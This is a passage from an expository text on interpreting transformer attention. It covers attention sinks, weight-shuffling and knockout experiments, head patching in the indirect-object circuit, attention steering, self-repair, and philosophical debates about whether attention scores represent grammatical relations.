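Most heads attend to the first token even when the text is a sequence of random tokens, with no grammar, coreference or topic. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing from other tokens. The last column suggests that models recognise it this way. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual vector is much longer than the others from an early layer onwards. When a text is one token repeated, every copy has the same vector under rotary encoding, so all of them resemble a first token and share the attention. GPT2-XL adds position to the vectors, which keeps the copies distinct.

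In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is unusually short, which by itself would lower its scores. Its scores are high because the key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Gu and colleagues also trained small models with six ways of handling position, including no position encoding, and sinks appeared in all of them. A high score for the first token therefore doesn't require rotary encoding or any other explicit signal of position.

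### Why models learn sinks

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. In a small model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent, and the loss was slightly lower. When they divided the sigmoid values by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1, the share rose to 30.2 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid without this division reduced the share from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, though the loss was a little higher (3.10 against 3.07).

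They also gave each head an extra learned key with a fixed value of zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the loss stayed about the same. When they fixed the extra value at a vector with a large norm instead, most heads stopped using the key and the first token became a sink again. So the heads seem to need somewhere to put weight without adding anything to the output.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that so many heads need to do nothing because sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after enough layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. They derive an upper bound on how much a change in one token can affect another. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens and add up the products. Weight on a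 sink reduces the weights along the other paths. Since the number of paths grows with depth and text length, they expected more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

In Llama 3.1, 46 per cent of heads had a strong sink (an average weight above 0.8) in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. Among 120-million-parameter models trained on the same total number of tokens, sinks were almost absent in those trained on texts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer texts.

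The evidence on text length is the stronger of the two, because these models differed in little else. Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold to compare several model families, and found that larger models had more sinks only in the Pythia family. Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the network when the prompt lacked its opening token. But Gemma may depend on this token for other reasons, so part of the spread could come from running the model under unfamiliar conditions.

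One head in Gemma's first layer combines a sink with a real match. It attends sharply to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening token. The value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the opening token, so the head does almost nothing unless the preceding token is an apostrophe. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that softmax transformers need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger.

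Models can also do without sinks if they have another way to switch a head off. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the output gates that Qwen3-Next uses. The gates cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in layer 21 from 83 to 4 per cent. In a 15-billion-parameter model, they also reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Extra parameters can't explain much of the improvement in perplexity, because a version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79.

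This result fits both explanations, since a closed gate prevents mixing just as a sink does. It also means that a head with little weight on the first token may still be inactive, because its gate may be closed.

### Telling a sink from a match

The simplest check is to run the same head on unrelated texts. If its highest score stays on the first token across them, or when linebreaks or random tokens replace the opening words, the score doesn't depend on that token's meaning. Gu and colleagues note that full stops and linebreaks can also become sinks, so the check should cover recurring tokens as well as fixed positions.

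Short sentences can mislead tests of generative models. In "Mary saw John", a head that always attends to the first token would count as finding the subject, unless a special opening token serves as the attention sink instead. Putting another sentence in front would show that the head isn't tracking the subject, because "Mary" would no longer be the first token.

A second sign is a short value vector, measured after W_O, such as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator token.

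Finally, one can remove the sink's contribution and measure the loss. The safe way is to set the sink's value to zero and keep its weight, which should change little if the token really is a sink. Deleting the token is a different experiment, because the softmax then redistributes its weight to the other tokens. In the worked example, the sink's value is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Deleting the sink raises the output from (0.046, 0.017) back to (0.665, 0.245), a factor of about 14. If many heads change like this at once, later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training.

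The damage from deleting the first tokens varies greatly between models and depends on training. When Xiao and colleagues dropped these tokens and kept only recent ones, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with a special token always first, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they left the token out. In a model trained without this fixed token, the first word of the text served as the sink, and omitting the special token raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70. A large loss after deleting a token doesn't show that the scores for it represented anything about the text.

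A sink's score may still carry some information about the token that attends to it. Wynrow and Sharkey found a query feature, active on a large share of tokens, that raises the scores of several heads for the opening token. The feature seems to switch those heads off. In such a head, a high score for the opening token could indicate that the head's usual output isn't useful for the receiving token, even though it doesn't indicate a relation between the two tokens.

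## Changing the scores to see what depends on them

Changing the score for "tiger" in the worked example changed the head's output by an amount that follows from the formulas. The formulas don't tell us whether the model will then write something different, because later layers may ignore the change or another head may supply the same information about "tiger". To find out, experimenters change scores or weights in a trained model, let the rest of the network run, and compare its predictions. (Chen and colleagues suppressed attention during training instead, which gave their models time to learn other methods.)

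Changes to the scores range from shuffling a whole row of weights to adjusting the scores of a few chosen tokens. We can learn more about a particular score from a more selective change.

### Shuffled weights and the dispute over explanation

Papers on language processing used to present attention weights as explanations, often by highlighting the words with the largest weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether a model's predictions depend on those words. Most of the models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors using one row of weights for the whole text. A final layer then turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive and answering questions about news articles.

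In one test, "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times, left the word vectors alone, and took the median change in the prediction. The change was often small, even when a few words had held most of the weight. In another test, the paper searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It measured this difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the new weights came close to this maximum. In one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times.

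Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would affect the prediction. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 in the recurrent models, compared with about 0.65 in simpler models that processed each word separately. They suspect the correlation is lower in recurrent models because these mix information from the whole text into every vector. The vector for "was" may already include the information that the film was a waste of time. If all the vectors contain much the same information, moving weight between words has little effect on the prediction. Among the exceptions was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital records. Changing its attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

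Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so the weights can't be set independently. Searching for new weights separately for each text doesn't produce a model that would compute them. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. The film reviews in these data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so very different weights will often give the same prediction.

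They ran several tests on models of the same kind. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. The first two columns of figures are for the full recurrent model, first with its own weights and then with equal weights. The last three are for a small network that processed each word without its context and combined the words using weights supplied from outside.

| Task | Full model, own weights | Full model, equal weights | Small network, equal weights | Small network, full model's weights | Small network, adversary's weights |
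|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On two further news classification tasks, equal weights lowered the full model's score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such tasks can't test whether attention explains anything, because the model does almost as well without it. On the other tasks, the full model's weights helped the small network, so they mark words useful for the prediction.

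Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the "adversary" in the last column, a complete model, to copy the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. This addresses their objection to the earlier search, and it partly succeeded. On IMDb, one adversary matched the original's F1 score, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although its weights diverged from the original's by 0.405. But on three of the four tasks, the small network performed poorly with weights from strongly divergent adversaries. They take this to mean that the original weights capture something the adversary's weights lack. The adversary may instead have learned to move information about "waste" to the vector for "was" and attend to it there. Its weights would then be useless to a network that sees each word alone, but they would still determine the adversary's predictions.

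Neither paper settles the matter for transformers. These classifiers have one row of weights per text, and everything the final layer receives passes through it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a row of weights for every token, and the residual stream carries each token's vector past the attention layers. If shuffling one head's row changes nothing, other heads may have supplied the same information. If shuffling every head's rows ruins the output, we still don't know which scores mattered. Both papers are also about which words matter for a prediction, whereas a score between "punched" and "tiger" is supposed to represent how two words are related.

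Attention sinks create another problem for shuffling in transformers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes the transformer version of the equal-weights test, in which token i gives weight 1/i to itself and to each earlier token in the chosen heads. In the earlier example with a sink, the head's output was (0.046, 0.017). Equal weights on its four tokens would make it (0.25, 0.25). The test is meant to remove the head's selectivity, but it would also increase the output of a head that had been nearly inactive, and any damage could come from that increase.

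### Knockout and the recall of facts

A knockout blocks attention only between chosen tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used knockouts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Predicting the answer at the last token requires information about the entity, Beats Music, and the relation, ownership. The researchers set the scores from the last token to the chosen tokens to −∞ in every head of several consecutive layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

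They tested the largest GPT-2 on 1,209 prompts that it completed correctly, blocking attention in 9 of its 48 layers at a time. For GPT-J, they used 1,199 prompts and blocked attention in 5 of its 28 layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the entity in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last token seems to collect information about the relation first, then about the entity.

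Geva and colleagues then looked for the layer at which the answer reaches the last token. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token that, when read as a prediction, ranked the right answer first. The table shows how this percentage changed when they limited what the last token could attend to.

| Attention from the last token | Prompts with the answer at the top (%) |
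|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 68.2 |
| Only to itself and the entity's last token | 44.4 |
| Not to itself | 39.4 |
| Not to tokens outside the entity | 31.5 |
| Not to the entity | 30.2 |
| Only to the first token of the text | 0 |

The entity's tokens clearly matter, but not all of the fall from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent is specific to them. Blocking only the last token's attention to itself reduces the figure to 39.4 per cent, even though the last token can still attend directly to the entity.

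In some models, much of the information about the entity comes from the feedforward parts of earlier layers. Geva and colleagues took the 50 words that the vector for the entity's last token most strongly predicts, and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia passages about the entity. This share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Setting the output of ten early feedforward parts to zero reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to the attention parts reduced it by less than 30 per cent. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than the feedforward parts to recall at this token.

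Attention also does more than copy an answer that is already prominent. When an attention layer ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the entity's own vector was about 1,000. In 30.2 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output parameters (W_V and W_O) by themselves link one of the entity's tokens to the answer. In those heads, the fact that Apple owns Beats Music would be in W_V and W_O, and the score would only determine which token they act on.

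A knockout also increases attention to the tokens it doesn't block, because the softmax gives them the blocked tokens' weight. The head loses information about some words and gains more about others, and the effect on the prediction combines the two. In "Beats Music is owned by", the blocked entity includes the first token, which serves as a sink in most of this model's heads on ordinary text. Blocking it forces those heads to move much of their weight elsewhere. Geva and colleagues found the same order of events when the relation came before the entity, so the sink probably doesn't explain the order, but it could contribute to the size of the effect.

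Information can also get around the block. Information about Beats Music may move to the word "is" in an early layer, then from there to the last token in a later one. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this and block several layers at once to make it less likely. This leakage makes a connection look less important than it is, so it doesn't undermine the large effects they found. A more serious limitation is that they blocked every head in those layers together, so their result shows that information has to pass from the entity to the last token, but not which head's scores are responsible.

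### Patching one head's weights

Patching can isolate a single head. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to attention weights in a study of gender bias. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, a likely continuation is "was caring", and if "she" is the farmer, it is "was screaming". They measured bias by the ratio

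y = p("was screaming") / p("was caring")

and then replaced "she" with "he", which makes the farmer a more stereotypical choice. This change can affect the ratio through the attention weights or in other ways, for instance because "he" itself makes "caring" less likely. To separate these, they defined three effects:

- The total effect is the proportional change in y when "he" replaces "she".
- The indirect effect is the change when the text keeps "she", but the chosen heads use the attention weights they would have had with "he".
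- The direct effect is the change when the text has "he", but the chosen heads keep their weights from "she".

Suppose the ratio is 0.50 with "she" and 0.70 with "he". The total effect is 0.70/0.50 − 1 = 0.40. If changing only one head's weights raises the ratio to 0.60, that head has an indirect effect of 0.20.

This design suits attention scores especially well. The two prompts differ only in their last word, and the causal mask keeps that word from affecting any earlier token, so the keys and values of "nurse" and "farmer" are the same in both runs, in every layer. The two rows of weights can differ only because of the pronoun's own vector, mainly through its query. An indirect effect therefore comes from distributing the weight differently over almost the same values.

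In GPT-2 small, most heads had little indirect effect. The largest effects were in the middle layers, and changing the weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all. Many of the other 134 heads also had effects, but they pushed the ratio the other way and so partly cancelled out. Changing all the heads at once had a larger indirect effect than direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent, so the heads acted largely independently.

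The effects are fairly small in absolute terms. In GPT-2 small, the total effect was 0.249, meaning switching the pronoun raised the ratio by about a quarter. This figure covers only 87 of the 160 prompts, because Vig and colleagues removed those with a negative total effect and those with the smallest positive ones. For all 160 prompts, the effect was 0.115. It was larger in GPT-2 XL, at 1.049 for the selected prompts and 0.660 for all of them. Results for encoder models such as BERT were mixed and depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

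Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person. So the weights of these heads influence whom the model treats as "she" or "he". They may do this by matching the pronoun to a stereotype rather than tracking whom it refers to, since "she" and "nurse" would match in the same way in a text where "she" was clearly the farmer.

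### Earlier heads that change a later head's scores

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced what determines the scores of a few important heads in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences to complete. In one of them, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names. A logit is the number the model gives a possible next token before the final softmax, so a difference of 1 makes one name e times as probable as the other. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

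Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work. Simplified, the process is this:

1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it. Their output indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
2. At the final token, four heads attend mainly to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
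3. The information enters the queries of three later heads, the Name Mover Heads, and lowers their scores for "John". They put 59 per cent of their weight on "Mary" on average, and copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to test the step from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers. It ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. It then ran the original again, but gave the Name Movers the queries they would have had if the S-Inhibition Heads had produced their output from the other version. This change reaches the Name Movers only through their queries, so it affects the prediction by changing their scores. The Name Movers' attention moved from "Mary" towards the first "John", and the logit difference fell significantly.

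The S-Inhibition Heads could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' output with the same heads' output on altered sentences. The table shows the resulting logit differences, which are negative when the model prefers "John".

| Information about the name | Position of "John" correct | Position reversed |
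|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results fit a simple sum well: position adds or subtracts about 2.31, and the name about 0.99. When both are reversed, the Name Movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

This suggests that the Name Movers' scores depend on which name the text hasn't repeated, and not directly on who receives the drink. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names occur twice, although Mary still receives the drink. In such texts, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent in the original sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent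 of the time, so adding a sentence didn't cause the errors by itself.

### Raising and lowering chosen scores

Patching can only use weights or queries that the model produces for some other text, but one can also set a score directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that multiplying a token's weight by m and rescaling the row to sum to 1 has the same effect as adding ln m to the token's score. In the worked example, doubling the weight of "tiger" before rescaling is equivalent to raising its score from 2 to 2.69, and its final weight rises from 0.665 to 0.799.

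Engineers use such changes to make models follow instructions more closely, which they call attention steering. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) treats existing methods as different ways of changing the scores before the softmax. One of them, PASTA, reduces the weights of all tokens outside the instruction in a selected group of heads. Another is SpotLight, which *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduced. It works on all heads and intervenes only when the instruction receives less than a target share of attention. If the instruction has a share p of a row and the target is t, adding the following amount to each of its scores reaches the target exactly:

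b = ln [ t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)) ]

To raise the share from 5 to 30 per cent, b has to be 2.10. The relative weights within the instruction stay the same, as do those outside it.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) changes the keys of the highlighted tokens instead, before the model computes any scores:

k′ = k + gPk

Adding gPk to a key k changes its score by g(q · Pk)/√d_k, which depends on the query q. Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying in certain learned directions, and g sets the strength of the change. Suppose P keeps only the first component and g is 1. The key of "tiger" in the worked example then changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1, 0). Its score rises from 2 to 3 with the query (2, 0, 2, 0) but stays at 1 with the query (0, 0, 2, 0). So this method can strengthen one kind of match, whereas adding a constant to a token's scores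 makes every query attend to it more.

When steering changes what a model writes, it shows that the output can depend on the scores, but not that the scores normally explain the behaviour. If a model ignores an instruction and then obeys after we triple the attention to that instruction, the original failure may still have had another cause. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. On prompts where the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, the words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent of the attention in both successes and failures. The forbidden word received 1.2 per cent in successes and 1.1 per cent in failures. These are averages over heads, so individual heads might still have differed.

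More attention to a token doesn't necessarily move the output in the desired direction either. "Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time" multiplies each attention weight by a measure of how much the token's value favours a given next word. If the weight is 0.1 and the value has an effect of −2 on that word, the contribution is −0.2, and doubling the weight makes it −0.4.

For questions about grammar, a narrower change is more informative than steering a whole instruction. For example, one could swap the scores of "tiger" and "panther" in a single head of an encoder model. In the worked example, this changes the output from (0.665, 0.245) to (0.245, 0.665). The row still contains the same three weights, and "punched" keeps its own, so the head is as selective as before. Timkey and Linzen ran this general kind of experiment on GPT-2's subject-tracking heads, with a mixed to negative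 result.

### When other heads compensate

A weak or null result is hard to interpret, because other heads can compensate for a change. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads together, which had the strongest positive effect on the prediction, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little before now strongly favoured "Mary". Wang and colleagues selected eight of these and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four resemble the original Name Movers, and the others have more varied attention patterns.

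They suspected that dropout caused the compensation, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors models that still work when something is missing. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Removing one attention layer caused another to take over part of its work, so dropout can't be the only explanation.

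Part of the compensation comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names and reduce their probability, including that of the right answer, "Mary". After the Name Movers are removed, these heads reduce the probability of "Mary" less. If a head's contribution to the logit difference changes from −1.5 to −0.5, for example, the change restores 1.0 of what was lost, although the contribution is still negative. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calculates that these two heads account for 39 per cent of the compensation in this task.

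Compensation is widespread but usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the model's training data. It averaged the results for each head over the 2 per cent of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. Later components compensated for many heads in the later layers, but a small, noticeable loss remained.

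One remedy is path patching, which measures a head's direct effect while holding all other heads at their original outputs, so that they can't compensate. This measures what the head contributes in the intact model. An ordinary knockout measures how well the model performs without the head, and it may perform well even if the head's direct effect is large.

Another remedy is to knock out the suspected backups as well. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether they had found all the relevant heads. Let C be the set of heads in their explanation, M the whole model, and F the average logit difference. For any subset K of C, they compared what remains after removing K from each:

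|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

If the explanation is complete, the full model and the explanation's 26 heads should perform about equally well after both lose the same subset of those heads. If the model has backups that the explanation leaves out, the full model will still perform well after the loss, but the remaining heads in the explanation will not. With none removed, the 26 heads alone reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, and removing random subsets produced only small gaps between the two. But a targeted search found subsets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. So even this detailed explanation misses some of what the model can do when parts of it are removed.

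### When an edit creates unfamiliar conditions

The opposite error is an edit that has a large effect unrelated to how the model normally works. For example, later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and setting the output to zero can move it far from that average. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. To knock out a head, they instead replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps what the head contributes to every sentence of that form.

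Averages and patches can still create combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose two components of a vector are always equal, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Patching only the first component can produce (−1, 1). A later neuron that responds only when the two differ is always inactive in normal use but will now affect the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions produce vectors outside a network's natural range. Some experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

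Changing attention weights is safer in one respect, because the head's output can't grow without limit. As long as the weights are not negative and sum to 1, the output is still a mixture of the tokens' existing values. But it can be a mixture that the head never produces on its own. If a head normally gives 93 per cent of its weight to a sink, moving all of that weight to "tiger" would put the head in an unusual state. Similarly, if two heads always attend to the same noun, redirecting only one of them would create an unusual combination.

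*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It records a component's normal activations and computes how far a patched activation a is from their mean μ, given their covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the check flags activations with D above 2. It calls a flagged activation harmful if the patch's effect is at least a tenth as large as the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise. For normally distributed vectors with 64 independent components, D is typically about 8, so the check would flag almost every ordinary activation unless one adjusts for the number of components. One would also expect a large effect if the patched component really matters, so the check can't distinguish a real effect from a spurious one by size.

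*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several ways to prevent the problem: replacing an activation with one from another real input, choosing the replacement value that disturbs the model least, or moving an edited activation back towards the range the model normally produces. It also tests methods for detecting harmful edits, using cases where the right verdict is known. Makelov and colleagues showed that even when the replacement comes from a real input, patching part of a vector can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues dispute how often this happens.

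When changing attention scores, a practical precaution is to record how much a head's score differences vary in ordinary sentences and stay within that range. Vig and colleagues' pronoun swap stays within it automatically, because every row of weights they insert is one the head produces for a nearly identical sentence.

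## Judging whether the content does the causal work

Someone who shouts "Stay off the slope!" in the mountains may set off an avalanche. The meaning of the words doesn't contribute to this effect, since any other words at the same volume would have done the same. Similarly, an attention score might track the subject of a verb and also affect the model's output, without the two facts being connected. Suppose a head reliably gives subjects high scores but passes on only the information that they are animals. Lowering the score for "tiger" would change the output, but the change would have nothing to do with "tiger" being the subject.

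### Representations and causal mediators

Krakauer and Ramsey raise a general form of this worry about the brain. They criticise a 2024 paper by Pohl and others, which proposed a test for neural representations based on information theory. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the argument, calling a neural state a "causal mediator" explains and predicts just as much as calling it a representation. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence, for example about how higher-level computations "consume" the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that criticises the same paper, accepts that there are cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis, but denies that a neuron's reliable response to a stimulus is evidence that the neuron represents it.

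The argument goes back to Ramsey's (2007) job description challenge, which demands that anyone who calls a state a representation explain what it does that makes it one. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the demand with kidneys. Once a physiologist has explained how kidneys filter blood, calling the filtering representational adds nothing. Similarly, one can describe how GPT-2 completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" entirely in terms of vectors, dot products and sums.

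One reply is that a claim about content predicts how changing a score will change the output, whereas a claim that the score is just a mediator predicts only that the output will change. Suppose the scores represent which noun is the subject. A model should continue "The keys to the cabinet usually" with a plural verb, but moving the highest score from "keys" to "cabinet" should produce a singular one. In "The keys to the cabinets usually", moving it from "keys" to "cabinets" should leave the verb plural.

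A defender of mediators can answer that the mediator is whatever makes later layers treat a noun as the subject. This description yields the same predictions as the content account, but only by using the content to define the mediator, so the two accounts differ in little more than name.

Yetman also replies that representations explain robust behaviour with one account where lower-level descriptions need many. The strength of this argument depends on the range of behaviour to be explained. If a score affects the verb in only one type of test sentence, a description in terms of vectors is just as short. But if the same score also affects answers to "Who threw the punch?" and the choice of a later pronoun, the claim that it represents the subject explains all three cases and predicts others.

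Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, offer a way to make such claims precise. In causal abstraction, a simple causal model describes a complicated system correctly if corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. The simple model for verb agreement could have two variables, the subject and the verb form, with the first determining the second. We then match the subject variable to the noun with the highest score in a certain head. The simple model is correct if, for every noun n in the sentence,

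verb form after giving n the highest score = form that agrees with n

Someone who tests this on 20 sentences can then check whether it holds for new nouns, longer sentences and other constructions. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about representation are most productively studied in the context of generalisation and prediction. The matching of variables has to stay fixed throughout, because choosing a new match for each sentence could make almost any simple model fit.

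The consumers that Krakauer and Ramsey ask for are the later steps that choose a verb or a name, not the softmax, because the softmax processes every head's scores alike. The best evidence about those steps comes from GPT-2's Name Mover Heads. Reversing the signals that set their scores made the model output "John" instead of "Mary", as one would predict from what the signals seemed to carry. But the test sentences all followed similar templates, so this result supports the reply from specific predictions better than the reply from robustness.

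### Whether a relation can be a cause

If attention scores have content, their success depends on whether they match the grammar of the sentence. This relation between scores and grammar may seem unable to cause anything, because the calculation uses only the numbers.

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) uses the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation to defend the causal role of relations. On this theory, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X and no other variable would change Y. Whatever changes X must affect Y only through X. In the paper, X is the degree of structural similarity between a representation and its target, and Y is the degree of success at a task. The main example is a rat's hippocampal map of its surroundings. If we distorted the map while the rat was in a familiar maze, the rat should get worse at finding food, in proportion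 to the distortion.

An obvious objection is that we can change the similarity only by changing the map or the maze, so we could just as well call the map's structure the cause. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map's structure explains what the rat does but not whether it succeeds. If we changed the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would behave differently from before and still find the food. We can predict its success from how well the map fits the maze, but not from the map alone.

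The same reasoning works for attention. Suppose an encoder model uses the scores in the row for "punched" to decide who did the punching.

| Sentence | Noun with the higher score | Model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | the tiger | Yes |
| The tiger punched the panther | panther | the panther | No |
| The panther punched the tiger | tiger | the tiger | No |
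| The panther punched the tiger | panther | the panther | Yes |

The scores alone determine the answer, but whether the answer is correct depends on how the scores fit the sentence.

A second relation, between the query of "punched" and the key of "tiger", is less puzzling because, as Mallory stresses, the dot product makes it available to later steps. This explains how the relation can have effects, but not why a model succeeds when its scores fit the grammar. For that we need Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's argument.

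One could also test their account by adding increasing amounts of noise to a head's scores, so that its hit rate for subjects fell from 90 to 70 and then to 50 per cent, and measuring how often verbs still agreed with their subjects. Noise that left the ranking of the nouns intact should reduce agreement much less.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect more similarity to help only within a certain range, because a very detailed map takes a lot of work to use and may fit past data too closely. When Chen and colleagues rewarded syntactic attention in BERT during training, its grammar didn't improve and its word prediction got worse. That result fits the expectation, but the reward may instead have done harm by taking attention away from other uses.

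### Detectors and models

Morgan doubts that structural representations differ from mere detectors, which Ramsey calls "receptors". A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature. The strip detects temperature, but its possible shapes also mirror the order of temperatures, so by the usual definition it is a structural representation too. If detectors are only relays, as Ramsey holds, structural representations may be only relays too.

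Gładziejewski and Miłkowski see two differences between maps and detectors such as the thermostat. The first is that the thermostat doesn't depend on how closely the strip's shapes mirror the temperatures. We could change the strip so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, and the thermostat would still work if each shape switched the furnace correctly. A map scrambled in this way would be useless. The second is that detectors only react. A person who turns left whenever she sees the church is responding to the city, whereas someone following satellite navigation is partly guided by what is stored in the device. People can also use a map to plan a trip they never take.

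Attention scores resemble maps in the first respect. The softmax responds to the differences between scores, so if a head gave subjects low scores and other nouns high ones, it would pass on the wrong information. But this is true of every head, and the structure being mirrored may consist only of one word being the subject and the others not. In the second respect, scores look more like detectors. A head computes them from the current tokens by a fixed rule and doesn't manipulate them afterwards to work out what would happen in some other case. (A generative model also attends to text it has written itself, and that text could describe a plan, but then the plan is in the text rather than in the scores.)

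The case for calling attention scores structural representations in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's sense is weaker than the case for saying that they carry content. Yetman's four conditions don't require a representation to be used when the thing it represents is absent. Ramsey would conclude that a score that only detects subjects doesn't represent them at all.

### Binding and routing

Another objection is that an attention weight, such as the 0.665 on "tiger", may only control how much information "punched" receives from that word, and not describe the sentence at all.

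*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) develops a related view using vector symbolic architectures, which store structured information in vectors. One of their basic operations, binding, combines a role, such as agent, with whatever fills it. For example, if the agent role is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "tiger" is (1, 1, −1, −1), multiplying them component by component gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stands for "the tiger is the agent". Multiplying this result by the role vector recovers the filler, (1, 1, −1, −1). Several such pairs can be stored together by adding their vectors. Retrieval then gives the filler plus some noise, which is removed by finding the most similar known vector.

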